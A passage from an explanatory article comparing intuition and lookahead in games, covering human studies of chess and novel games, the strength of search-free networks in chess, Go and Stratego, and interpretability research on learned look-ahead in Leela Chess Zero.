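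All the players who failed looked for something better than their first idea, and they searched for about as long as the successful players at their level. The typical search lasted less than half a minute, although they had five minutes for each position. It is unclear how many would have succeeded if they had kept looking.

Eye movements help explain why these searches failed. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the gaze of candidate masters working on the smothered-mate position. The players said they were searching for a better solution but kept looking at features connected with the one they had already found. None of them found the shorter win (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*). Players who saw only the version without the smothered mate all found the shorter win, and their gaze settled on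 the squares that mattered shortly before they answered. They took 37 seconds on average, while comparable players who had first seen the version with both wins took 78 seconds because the old idea still slowed them down after it had stopped working.

The effect is weaker when the familiar move is bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that all of their experts and most of their novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder, and gradually stopped looking at the features connected with it.

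These results suggest that brief lookahead is much better at exposing a failing idea than at finding an alternative to a workable one. Looking a few plies ahead can reveal the trouble a blunder causes, but it shows nothing alarming about a good but inferior move. Monte Carlo tree search partly guards against this problem by giving a bonus to rarely visited moves. Human players apparently have to rely on effort or broader knowledge to consider moves they would otherwise neglect.

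### Outside one's own openings

Chess players specialize in certain openings, so a position can be routine for one expert and unfamiliar to another of equal strength. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used this to study how much specific experience matters. When expert players solved problems from their own openings, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation (around 200 rating points) stronger. They had a similar advantage in remembering positions.

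The players also looked deeper and considered fewer alternatives in their own openings than outside them. This is probably because players normally recognize which few moves deserve attention, and without that recognition they have to spread the same effort over more moves. If so, losing intuition also makes lookahead less efficient, so players can't simply replace intuition with lookahead.

Changing the rules is a more drastic form of novelty. In a 1989 study that Bilalić and colleagues describe, Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Deep changes to the game's structure disrupted experts more than novices, although the experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that this is a poor test of flexibility within a field, because changing the rules creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. But because the game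 is new, the study is useful for judging how far experience carries over. Much of the experts' skill survived the change, even though some of their habits got in the way.

Chess960 could help test intuition, since it keeps the rules of chess but makes memorized openings useless. Just comparing how well people play Chess960 and standard chess would not isolate intuition, because unfamiliar positions also make calculation harder. A better test would also vary the thinking time. If players can make up for missing intuition by looking ahead, extra time should help them more in Chess960 than in standard chess.

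### Playing a game for the first time

Even in an unfamiliar opening, a chess player has thousands of hours of chess to draw on. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, by Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), examines what people do when they have almost no experience with a game. The researchers designed 121 two-player games that resemble tic-tac-toe but have different boards and rules. Players place pieces on a grid, usually trying to make a row of a given length. In some games, only diagonal rows count. In others, the second player starts with two pieces, or whoever completes a row first loses.

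About 1,100 people took part in three sets of studies. Some judged games they had never played, others played a game for the first time, and a third group watched beginners play and predicted their next moves. Collins and colleagues compared the results with a computer model they call the Intuitive Gamer.

To choose a move, the model scores every empty square by how much a piece there would advance its own goal and obstruct the opponent's. It looks no more than one move ahead, which is what "flat" means in the paper's title. An earlier version of the work, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, gives the score as

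V = 2^(1−d) + 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂).

Here d is the distance from the center of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1. n₁ is the length of the longest row the move would give the player, counting only rows that could still win. n₂ is the length of the longest row it would deny the opponent, minus 0.5 because people tend to favor attack over defense. Moves that complete or block a winning row get extra weight.

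Suppose four in a row wins, and a player is considering two squares, each at distance 0.5 from the center. The first would extend the player's own row to three and deny the opponent a single piece, for a score of about 10.8. The other would leave the player with a single piece but stop the opponent from making three, for a score of about 9.1. The model picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to e^V, so between these two it would choose the first about 85% of the time.

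The model judges a game as a whole by simulating both sides' moves in a handful of games and counting the results. Each simulation may run to the end of the game, but it follows a single line of play without going back to examine alternatives.

In one study, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board, and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player. From these estimates, the researchers calculated the first player's expected payoff, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If someone expects 20% of games to end in a draw and the first player to win 75% of the rest, the expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4. The table shows how well different models accounted for people's estimates across the 121 games.

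| Model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 81% |
| Deeper search, about five moves, with a more sophisticated evaluation | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |
| Intuitive Gamer without random choice | 53% |
| Random moves | 47% |

Because people disagree with one another, no model could be expected to explain much more than 82%. The Intuitive Gamer came very close to that limit while evaluating about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper model. Six imagined games per judgment best matched how much people's estimates varied. Changing only the search depth also made the fit worse, so the deeper model's different evaluation cannot fully explain its worse fit.

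People's estimates were reasonable but not especially accurate. In the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variance in people's estimates. The Intuitive Gamer matched the estimates more closely than the correct answers did, so it seems to capture some of people's mistakes too. Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. Three quantities from the model's simulations explained 57% of the variance in these ratings, close to the limit of about 60%. The three quantities were the balance between the players, the length of the game, and the advantage of thoughtful play over random play.

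Another 302 people played one another, each trying five new games and tic-tac-toe once. On a geometric average over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer gave the move a person chose about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and about twice the probability under random play. It predicted people's moves best of the three models in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse on tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and on some games in which completing a row loses. In the last study, 314 people predicted beginners' moves from 249 positions, and the Intuitive Gamer again came closest to their predictions.

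A beginner has no memory of good moves in a game they have just learned, but can work out from the rules what counts as progress and what counts as a threat. The model likewise evaluates moves based on the game's goal, whereas learned intuition relies on patterns stored through practice at that game. The model's lookahead is no deeper than that of the one-ply method that Ruoss and colleagues count as play without search.

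A model that fits people's choices well does not necessarily describe how they think. Zhang and colleagues found some more direct evidence when they gave participants an optional practice board. Many used it to play against imaginary opponents, often rather badly. This supports the view that people respond to a new game by simulating it.

The games may not have been entirely new to the players. Most people know tic-tac-toe or Connect Four and may have reused ideas from them, such as blocking a row. Collins and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to chess, Go or entirely different kinds of games, where progress is harder to measure from the rules alone.

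Beginners may be able to look further ahead than these results suggest. The participants played each game only once, which gave them little reason to study it closely. In an exploratory analysis, Collins and colleagues found that the one-step model fit best in the early and middle stages of a game, while versions with deeper search did about as well near the end. By then fewer squares are left to consider, and players may care more about each move. People may therefore keep their simulations shallow partly because looking further is rarely worth the effort.

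## How strong are neural networks that play without search?

Researchers can switch off a game program's search and let its neural network play alone. Comparing the same network with and without search directly measures what lookahead adds. Studies of human players can only limit the time available for calculation, because nobody can stop a person from calculating.

Most of these measurements come from games with the usual rules and common openings. The positions are only slightly new to the network, because it trained on many similar ones. The results show how good learned intuition can be in fairly familiar positions.

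### AlphaGo Zero without its search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Like AlphaZero's, its network learned from the program's own searches. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, the researchers entered the program in a tournament against its predecessors, with five seconds per move. They also entered the network alone, which played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

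| Program | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Without search, the network came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional two years earlier using search and 176 graphics processors. That gap gives the network an expected score of about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

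But the same network with search was 2,130 points stronger. By the Elo formula, the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody could confirm that figure by direct play, because a gap this wide is estimated from results against programs of intermediate strength. Still, search clearly accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's superiority over human players.

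### Training a network to play alone

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to guide a search, while Ruoss and colleagues used their 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations to train networks that would play without one. Stockfish scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, so the researchers converted each score c with the formula

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and three pawns become 75%.

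Each network was trained to predict one of three things: the value of each move, the value of each position, or just the move that Stockfish ranked first, which is known as behavioral cloning. The table shows how much stronger the first two methods were than cloning, using small networks of 9 million parameters.

| Training target | Examples from 1 million games | Elo lead over cloning, same games | Elo lead over cloning, same number of examples |
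|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 1.6 billion | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 55 million | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's preferred move | 55 million | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so learning move values provides about 30 times as many examples from the same games. With equal numbers of examples, the two value methods were about equally strong. The position-value method constructs the board after each move and the move-value method does not, so looking one ply ahead apparently brought no advantage of its own. Cloning probably did worse because its examples identify the best move but don't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or lost the queen.

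For their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on the move values. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network gives a probability for each bin. The value of a move is the average over the bins:

Q(s, a) = sum over z of z · P(z | s, a),

where z is the chance of winning that a bin stands for. If the network gives a 70% probability to a bin near 0.6 and 30% to a bin near 0.2, the move is worth 0.48. The program plays the legal move with the highest value.

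The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 tactical puzzles, in which every move of the solution had to be right. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with a search of 400 simulations per move, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. The network also learned to give up material for a lasting advantage. In one game against a human, it sacrificed two pawns because White's bishop could not stop both of Black's remaining pawns from promoting. The network's moves matched Stockfish's analysis.

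### Different results against humans and programs

The network earned its 2,895 rating in 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess, and its 2,299 rating in 228 games against bots. Part of the gap comes from the separate player pools, and part probably comes from the network's style. Chess masters who examined the games found that it played aggressively and favored moves that gave the opponent difficult problems, even when other moves were objectively better. Humans often failed to solve these problems in blitz, but programs that search were much better at refuting the moves. In most of its losses to these programs, the network lost because of a single tactical blunder.

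The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Training assigned a value of 100% to every forced mate, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in ten. Advantages above about 13 pawns also looked alike, because the conversion formula puts them all in the highest bin, which starts at 99.2%. The network has no record of its earlier plans, so it could begin one winning line, switch to another on the next move, and end up drawing or losing. This matters more against bots than against humans, who tend to resign.

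To fix the problem, Ruoss and colleagues let the program consult Stockfish in clearly won positions. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The published ratings therefore do not measure the network playing entirely alone. Stockfish did not help it reach winning positions, but probably saved some wins that the network would have missed. With this help, failure to finish won games should explain less of the gap between the two ratings.

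### How much search adds in chess

The same study offers a better measure of the value of search because it includes two other programs, each with search switched on and off. They are AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. All versions played in one tournament, with 400 games between each pair.

| Program | Most probable move, one pass | Best value after each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
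|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |

Search raised Leela's rating by 566 points over its policy alone. The policy's expected score against the full program is therefore about 4%, which could mean 8 draws and 92 losses in 100 games. AlphaZero's policy has an expected score of about 2% against AlphaZero with search. Applying the value function to each legal move narrows the gap, but Leela's expected score against the full program is still only about 7%.

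Leela took about 4 milliseconds to choose a move by policy and 116 milliseconds with search, so search gained 566 points but took roughly 27 times as long. Evaluating every legal move took 117 milliseconds because the program evaluated them one at a time. Selective search took about the same time as this broad but shallow check and scored 440 points higher.

The Leela and AlphaZero networks were trained to guide search, which might put them at a disadvantage when they play without it. But the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained for search-free play reached a rating of only 2,299 in this tournament. That was 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training values, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against that version. The researchers concluded that they had distilled a good approximation of Stockfish, but could not say whether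 larger networks would close the rest of the gap.

### Better networks with the same data

Later progress came mostly from designing networks to suit the chessboard. The network of Ruoss and colleagues took a position as a line of 77 characters. This puts opposite corners of the board far apart, even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and learns how each pair of squares is related. It reached a rating of 2,347 when choosing moves by policy alone, with about a thirtieth of the computation used by the Ruoss network.

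*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by letting the relations between squares change with the position. For example, one part of the network followed many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly the king's movement in the endgame. The researchers trained the network on games that Leela played against itself with search. They set their rating scale using the earlier network's rating of 2,299, so the figures are roughly comparable.

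| Network | How it chooses | Elo rating | Computation per move, in billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy | 2,374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer | Value after each legal move | 2,466 | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest network | Value of each legal move | 2,299 | 427 |
| Leela's older convolutional network | Policy | 2,096 | 12.5 |
| Leela's older convolutional network | Value after each legal move | 2,168 | 249 |

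Chessformer's policy beat the largest earlier network with about 1/56 of the computation. But even the stronger version of Chessformer is nearly 400 points below the 2,858 that a different Leela network reached with 400 simulations.

The better network also improved play with search. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer into the full Leela program, Leela gained 105 to 112 points over the version with the older network at three time limits. By comparison, 14 months of development had improved Stockfish by about 46 points. With Chessformer networks, Leela won three online tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

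The change of network raised the policy's rating by 278 points when it played without search, but raised the full program's rating by only about 110, so better intuition seems to narrow the gap between them without closing it. This comparison is rough, because the ratings come from different tournaments and strong programs draw many of their games. But a smaller gain for the full program makes sense, since search can already correct some of the weaker network's errors.

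A network can evaluate some positions more accurately than a deep search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Their network gave a 92.8% probability to the only move that drew, and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish had examined 11 billion positions and still rated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. Looking further ahead probably didn't help because its value function still scored the positions at the end of each line as winning. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a strength of their network, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

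### Training without search and finding long mates

Chessformer learned to imitate a search, so some of its weakness might come from its training rather than its lack of lookahead. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) identify two possible problems with this training in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. The move that a search visits most is not necessarily the best one for a player that cannot search afterwards. A search-free player also makes different mistakes, so it ends up in positions that the search rarely reached.

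To address both problems, they continued training the released network by having it play against itself without search. The training signal for a move was the change in the estimated chance of winning,

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where s′ is the position after the move and v is the estimated score for the side to move. The subtraction from 1 is needed because the opponent moves next. A penalty also discouraged the network from dropping moves that the original network considered promising. Without any such restraint, the network settled on a single opening line with 99.9% probability.

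The highest-rated version gained only about 17 points and scored 361 wins, 318 draws and 321 losses against the original. It was the best of many versions, so this gain is probably slightly exaggerated. The experiment used just 2,000 training steps, and longer training might achieve more. So far, though, there is little sign that training a network for search-free play can recover the hundreds of points that search provides.

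The original network's weakness is clear when a win requires a long sequence of moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on positions with a forced checkmate, where every move it made had to preserve the mate. They used 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five.

| Forced mate in | Positions solved | Implied chance of a correct first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
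| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, but this does not fully explain the decline. A player who found each move 99% of the time would still solve 95% of mates in five. The last column shows each success rate divided by the one above it, as an estimate of how often the network finds the first move. If we assume, as this estimate does, that a correct first move in a mate in five leaves a typical mate in four, then the first move becomes much harder to find as the mate gets longer. A search can check the nine plies of a mate in five move by move, while the network has to recognize the mate from the position where it begins.

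On a larger set of 100,000 puzzles, the network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions, and in 71% of those cases the right move was its second choice. This helps explain why search adds so much to an already strong policy. A search guided by the network's move probabilities would try the right move early and could find that it wins. These results don't show whether the network already does something like lookahead internally.

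### Solving more puzzles but playing worse

Puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well a network plays whole games, even when they suggest that it has nearly caught up with search. Miłosz and colleagues showed this by training another copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles.

| | Original network | Network trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles solved | 93.9% | 96.8% |
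| Puzzles rated 2400 or higher solved | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Elo rating relative to the original | 0 | −258 |

The puzzle-trained network won 169 games against the original, drew 101 and lost 730. It had become better at solving puzzles it had never seen, so it had not merely memorized solutions. Miłosz and colleagues attribute its weaker play to training on positions that differ from those it reaches in its own games. Puzzles always have a winning tactic, while most positions in a game do not, so the network may have learned to attack when it should have made a quiet move.

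This matters for using learned intuition in new situations. The network was strong in ordinary games until a short period of training on unrepresentative positions damaged its play there, even though the rules had not changed. The gap between puzzles and games was even wider for a version trained by self-play with too strong a push toward random exploration. It still solved 83% of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original.

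### Is search-free play at grandmaster level?

Ruoss and colleagues described their network's 2,895 rating against humans as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues object to that label and prefer "master," even though their own network is stronger. They point out that the evidence against humans comes almost entirely from online blitz, where ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of the same strength. The only other recorded games between this line of networks and humans are five exhibition games against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested one of these networks at classical time controls, which give players hours for a game.

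More time helps human players, who can use it to calculate, but a search-free network plays just as well with a few seconds as with three hours. The grandmasters studied by Vidulich and Tsang gave away nearly twice as much per move in blitz as in slow games. In a classical match, human players would therefore have time for the lookahead they mostly lack in blitz, and they could use it to look for the network's tactical errors.

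The network may still be good enough to beat many grandmasters at blitz. But players earn the grandmaster title through results in slow games, and the available evidence is not enough to show whether a network without search would earn it.

### Stratego, where search is harder

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a program knows which position it is searching from. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player learns the identity of an opposing piece only when it fights one of their own. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and the opponent's moves give only indirect clues about which one they chose. A strong player must also vary its own moves unpredictably, or the opponent will learn what its pieces are.

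These difficulties led DeepMind to build its Stratego program, DeepNash, largely without search during play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) review its record in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022, but most of the strongest players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

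Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which adds search. For each move, the program does the following:

1. A network trained on the program's own games guesses the hidden pieces many times, favoring likely arrangements.
2. For each possible move, the program plays the game forward from these guesses for up to 40 plies, using its policy to choose moves for both sides.
3. It averages the value estimates of the positions reached.
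4. It raises the probability of moves with better averages, while staying fairly close to the original policy, and then picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Its improvement over DeepNash came partly from search and partly from much more effective training of its policy. In tests against other programs, the policy alone was rated 2,095 and the full program, with search, 2,218. The 123-point difference corresponds to an expected score of 67% for the full program against the policy alone.

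That is a much smaller gain than in chess, but the two are hard to compare. Good Stratego play is partly random, which shrinks rating differences. The program's search also makes only one limited adjustment to its policy, so a better search might add more.

Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per player, was used to test the network directly against people. The researchers had not finished training the network that guesses hidden pieces, so they first tested the policy alone. Each series lasted 50 games.

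| Opponent's world ranking | Version of Ataraxos | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Without search | 29 | 4 | 17 | 62% |
| 3 | Without search | 36 | 2 | 12 | 74% |
| 1 (Niemeijer) | Without search | 26 | 3 | 21 | 55% |
| 1 (Niemeijer) | With search | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% |

The policy won all three of its series without any lookahead, although 50 games are too few to establish that it was stronger than Niemeijer. The program scored better against him with search, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style. There is similar evidence from another hidden-information game, the online strategy game Generals.io. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy by self-play alone, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

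Search can also make a good Stratego policy worse. When Sokota and colleagues removed the restraint that kept the search close to the original policy, the program's rating fell to 1,733, which is 362 points below the policy's rating without search. The program predicted the opponent's replies with its own policy, so an unrestrained search chose moves that worked well against that policy but poorly against other opponents.

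## Does a network that does not search still look ahead internally?

A network that picks a move in one forward pass doesn't build a tree of continuations, but it may still look ahead. Each layer works on the results of the one before, and training may have taught some layers to work out what would happen a few plies later. If so, strong play without search would show that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to, rather than that intuition is enough.

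The difference between stored patterns and a procedure for working out consequences matters most in new situations, because the procedure could still work in positions unlike any in training, where the patterns may not apply. Researchers can't tell which one a network uses from its results in ordinary games, so they have examined what networks compute when choosing a move.

### Traces of later moves in a chess network

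*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates these activations, and components called attention heads pass information between squares.

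In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. To find the knight move by looking ahead, a player must consider the rook move, the third ply, before playing the first.

The researchers wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve. Starting from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they discarded those that a smaller and weaker Leela network could solve, as well as those that the main network got wrong. About 22,500 remained. They then used a technique called activation patching to find out which squares held information that the network needed:

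1. Change the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the main network's preferred move changes but the weaker network's output hardly does.
2. Run the main network on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original board, but in one layer replace the activations of a single square with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

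The measure is the drop in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third ply lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, which were bound to matter, the most influential other square averaged a drop of only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. So the network's choice of first move depends on something stored on the third-ply square, although patching does not reveal what that is.

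Jenner and colleagues next found one route that this information takes. A particular attention head often passes information from the third-ply square to the square where the first move lands. They cut that link, which is one number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention heads. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between, and these seem to help the network compute what a piece would do after the third ply. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the third-ply square through the heads that matched the moving piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

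Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that learns to predict a fact from another network's activations. It predicted the landing square of the third ply correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it, so this result is most informative alongside the other two.

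Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network searches. They looked at one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares lines. They also used only a small selection of unusually difficult puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the move at the fifth ply of a line and weak evidence of the one at the seventh. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two lines that the network rated about equally. Disturbing the third-ply square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, so the network does seem to compare them.

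These effects depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. Information about the third ply mattered a lot when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, but much less when the third ply recaptured on the square of the reply. One attention head mattered mainly when checkmate was near, and another mainly when it was not. A general method of looking ahead should depend less on these details. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

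### Lookahead or long patterns?

A reader had already raised this problem in the comments on a post by Jenner (2024) with the same title as the paper, suggesting that the network may have learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. For example, it could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the black king is in the corner, its escape square is covered, and a rook is ready to come to the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4 or a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

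A network of this kind would also need information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can get there safely. Patching that square or cutting the link from h4 to g6 would hurt its play, and a probe could read off the rook move, just as in a network that looks ahead. The two would differ on a combination of pieces that the network had never seen. If no training position had a bishop blocking this mate, the pattern would still favor the sacrifice, while a player who looked ahead would consider the position after the rook move and notice the block.

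Jenner replied that the two possibilities lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, for their mirror image, for rook checkmates along any file, or for checkmates in general. An algorithm that relies on almost no specific knowledge is at the far end. Jenner guessed that Leela's network is somewhere in the middle, and pointed out that it uses the same attention heads in a wide range of positions.

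The reader answered that the argument does not need a sharp boundary, and suggested a thought experiment in which a network learns both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but one type of combination is left out of the checkmate training only. A network that looks ahead can still predict the mate by following its own good moves to the end, while one that relies on patterns will fail because it has never connected that combination with checkmate. Jenner expected a network to pass if the omitted type was narrow, but was much less sure if it was broad.

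The reader is right that the three experiments cannot settle the matter, because the puzzles came from ordinary games and nobody checked whether the network had trained on similar combinations. Jenner's reply is still useful because it replaces a question about labels with one that researchers can test, which is how far from its training examples the mechanism keeps working. Miłosz and colleagues found that a newer Leela network's success fell steeply on longer mates. This fits either a short internal lookahead or patterns that become rarer as they get longer.

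### Finding the right move and then dropping it

Internal lookahead is of little use unless the network acts on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of positions in which the same Leela network apparently computes the right move but then plays another.

To see how the network's choice of move develops, the researchers read one from every layer. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept only those layers' rescaling steps, and passed the result to the part of the network that normally turns the final activations into move probabilities. This gave each layer a policy that could play chess. A tournament between these policies produced the following ratings, on a scale set by an earlier rating of Leela's policy.

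| Layers completed | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,117 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| 15 (full network) | 2,268 |

More than 1,100 points came from the last three layers. The ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until late in the network, so the earlier layers did not simply hold a vaguer version of the final answer. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed across the layers from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

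Sometimes the correct move emerged partway through the network's computation and then disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of its later moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played for it. The network could therefore carry out the rest of the combination, even though it had failed to play the first move.

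The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The correct first move was usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate, about half of these in two moves.

An intermediate layer might have picked the right move by luck, or because it favored checks. To test whether lookahead contributed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The third-ply square was again unusually important. Cutting the single attention link again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than cutting all the other links in that head. A probe identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

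The mechanism, whatever it is, was therefore working in these positions too. It is harder to show that it caused an intermediate layer to rank the correct move first. The best evidence comes from puzzles in which patching had revealed lookahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the one link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, the same information may have reached the layer by other routes, or the layer may have ranked the move first using simpler heuristics.

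In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value function gave a better chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. Comparing the values of these two positions, which takes a single ply of explicit lookahead, would therefore have corrected nearly all of these errors.

### Why the last layers change the move

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play. To test this, they borrowed four measures from the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish: the safety of one's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, one's own threats, and the opponent's threats. For each layer they calculated how much its policy would change a measure on average,

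Δc(layer) = sum over moves m of π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m and Δc(m) is the change in the measure when someone plays it. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 30% to a move that worsens it by 0.4, the result is 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02. Early and middle layers favored attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

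The researchers then pushed the activations in the opposite direction, a technique called steering, using a direction they had derived from ordinary games rather than puzzles. The best setting weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats one layer before the end, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions had much less effect.

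This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the preference may have suppressed a solution the network had already found less often than the result suggests. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, or at least none that had ranked first. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices and checks, so making any network more aggressive should help it solve some puzzles. It might also make the network worse at ordinary chess, as happened to the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzles.

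Another test ruled out the possibility that the network's training targets favored the wrong move. Leela's policy learns to match the visit counts of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. The network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. It probably learned to prefer quiet moves to sacrifices, which is right in most games, and applied this preference to unusual positions where it is wrong.

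In a new situation, a network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move, because internal lookahead is only one of several influences on its output and a habit from training can outweigh it. In an explicit search, a line that leads to checkmate raises the value of its first move, whatever probability the policy initially gave that move. When the researchers turned Leela's search back on, it solved the forgotten puzzles given enough time, though it took longer than it would have if the last layer had not changed the policy.

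### Networks that learn to plan in Sokoban

The evidence for a general procedure is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

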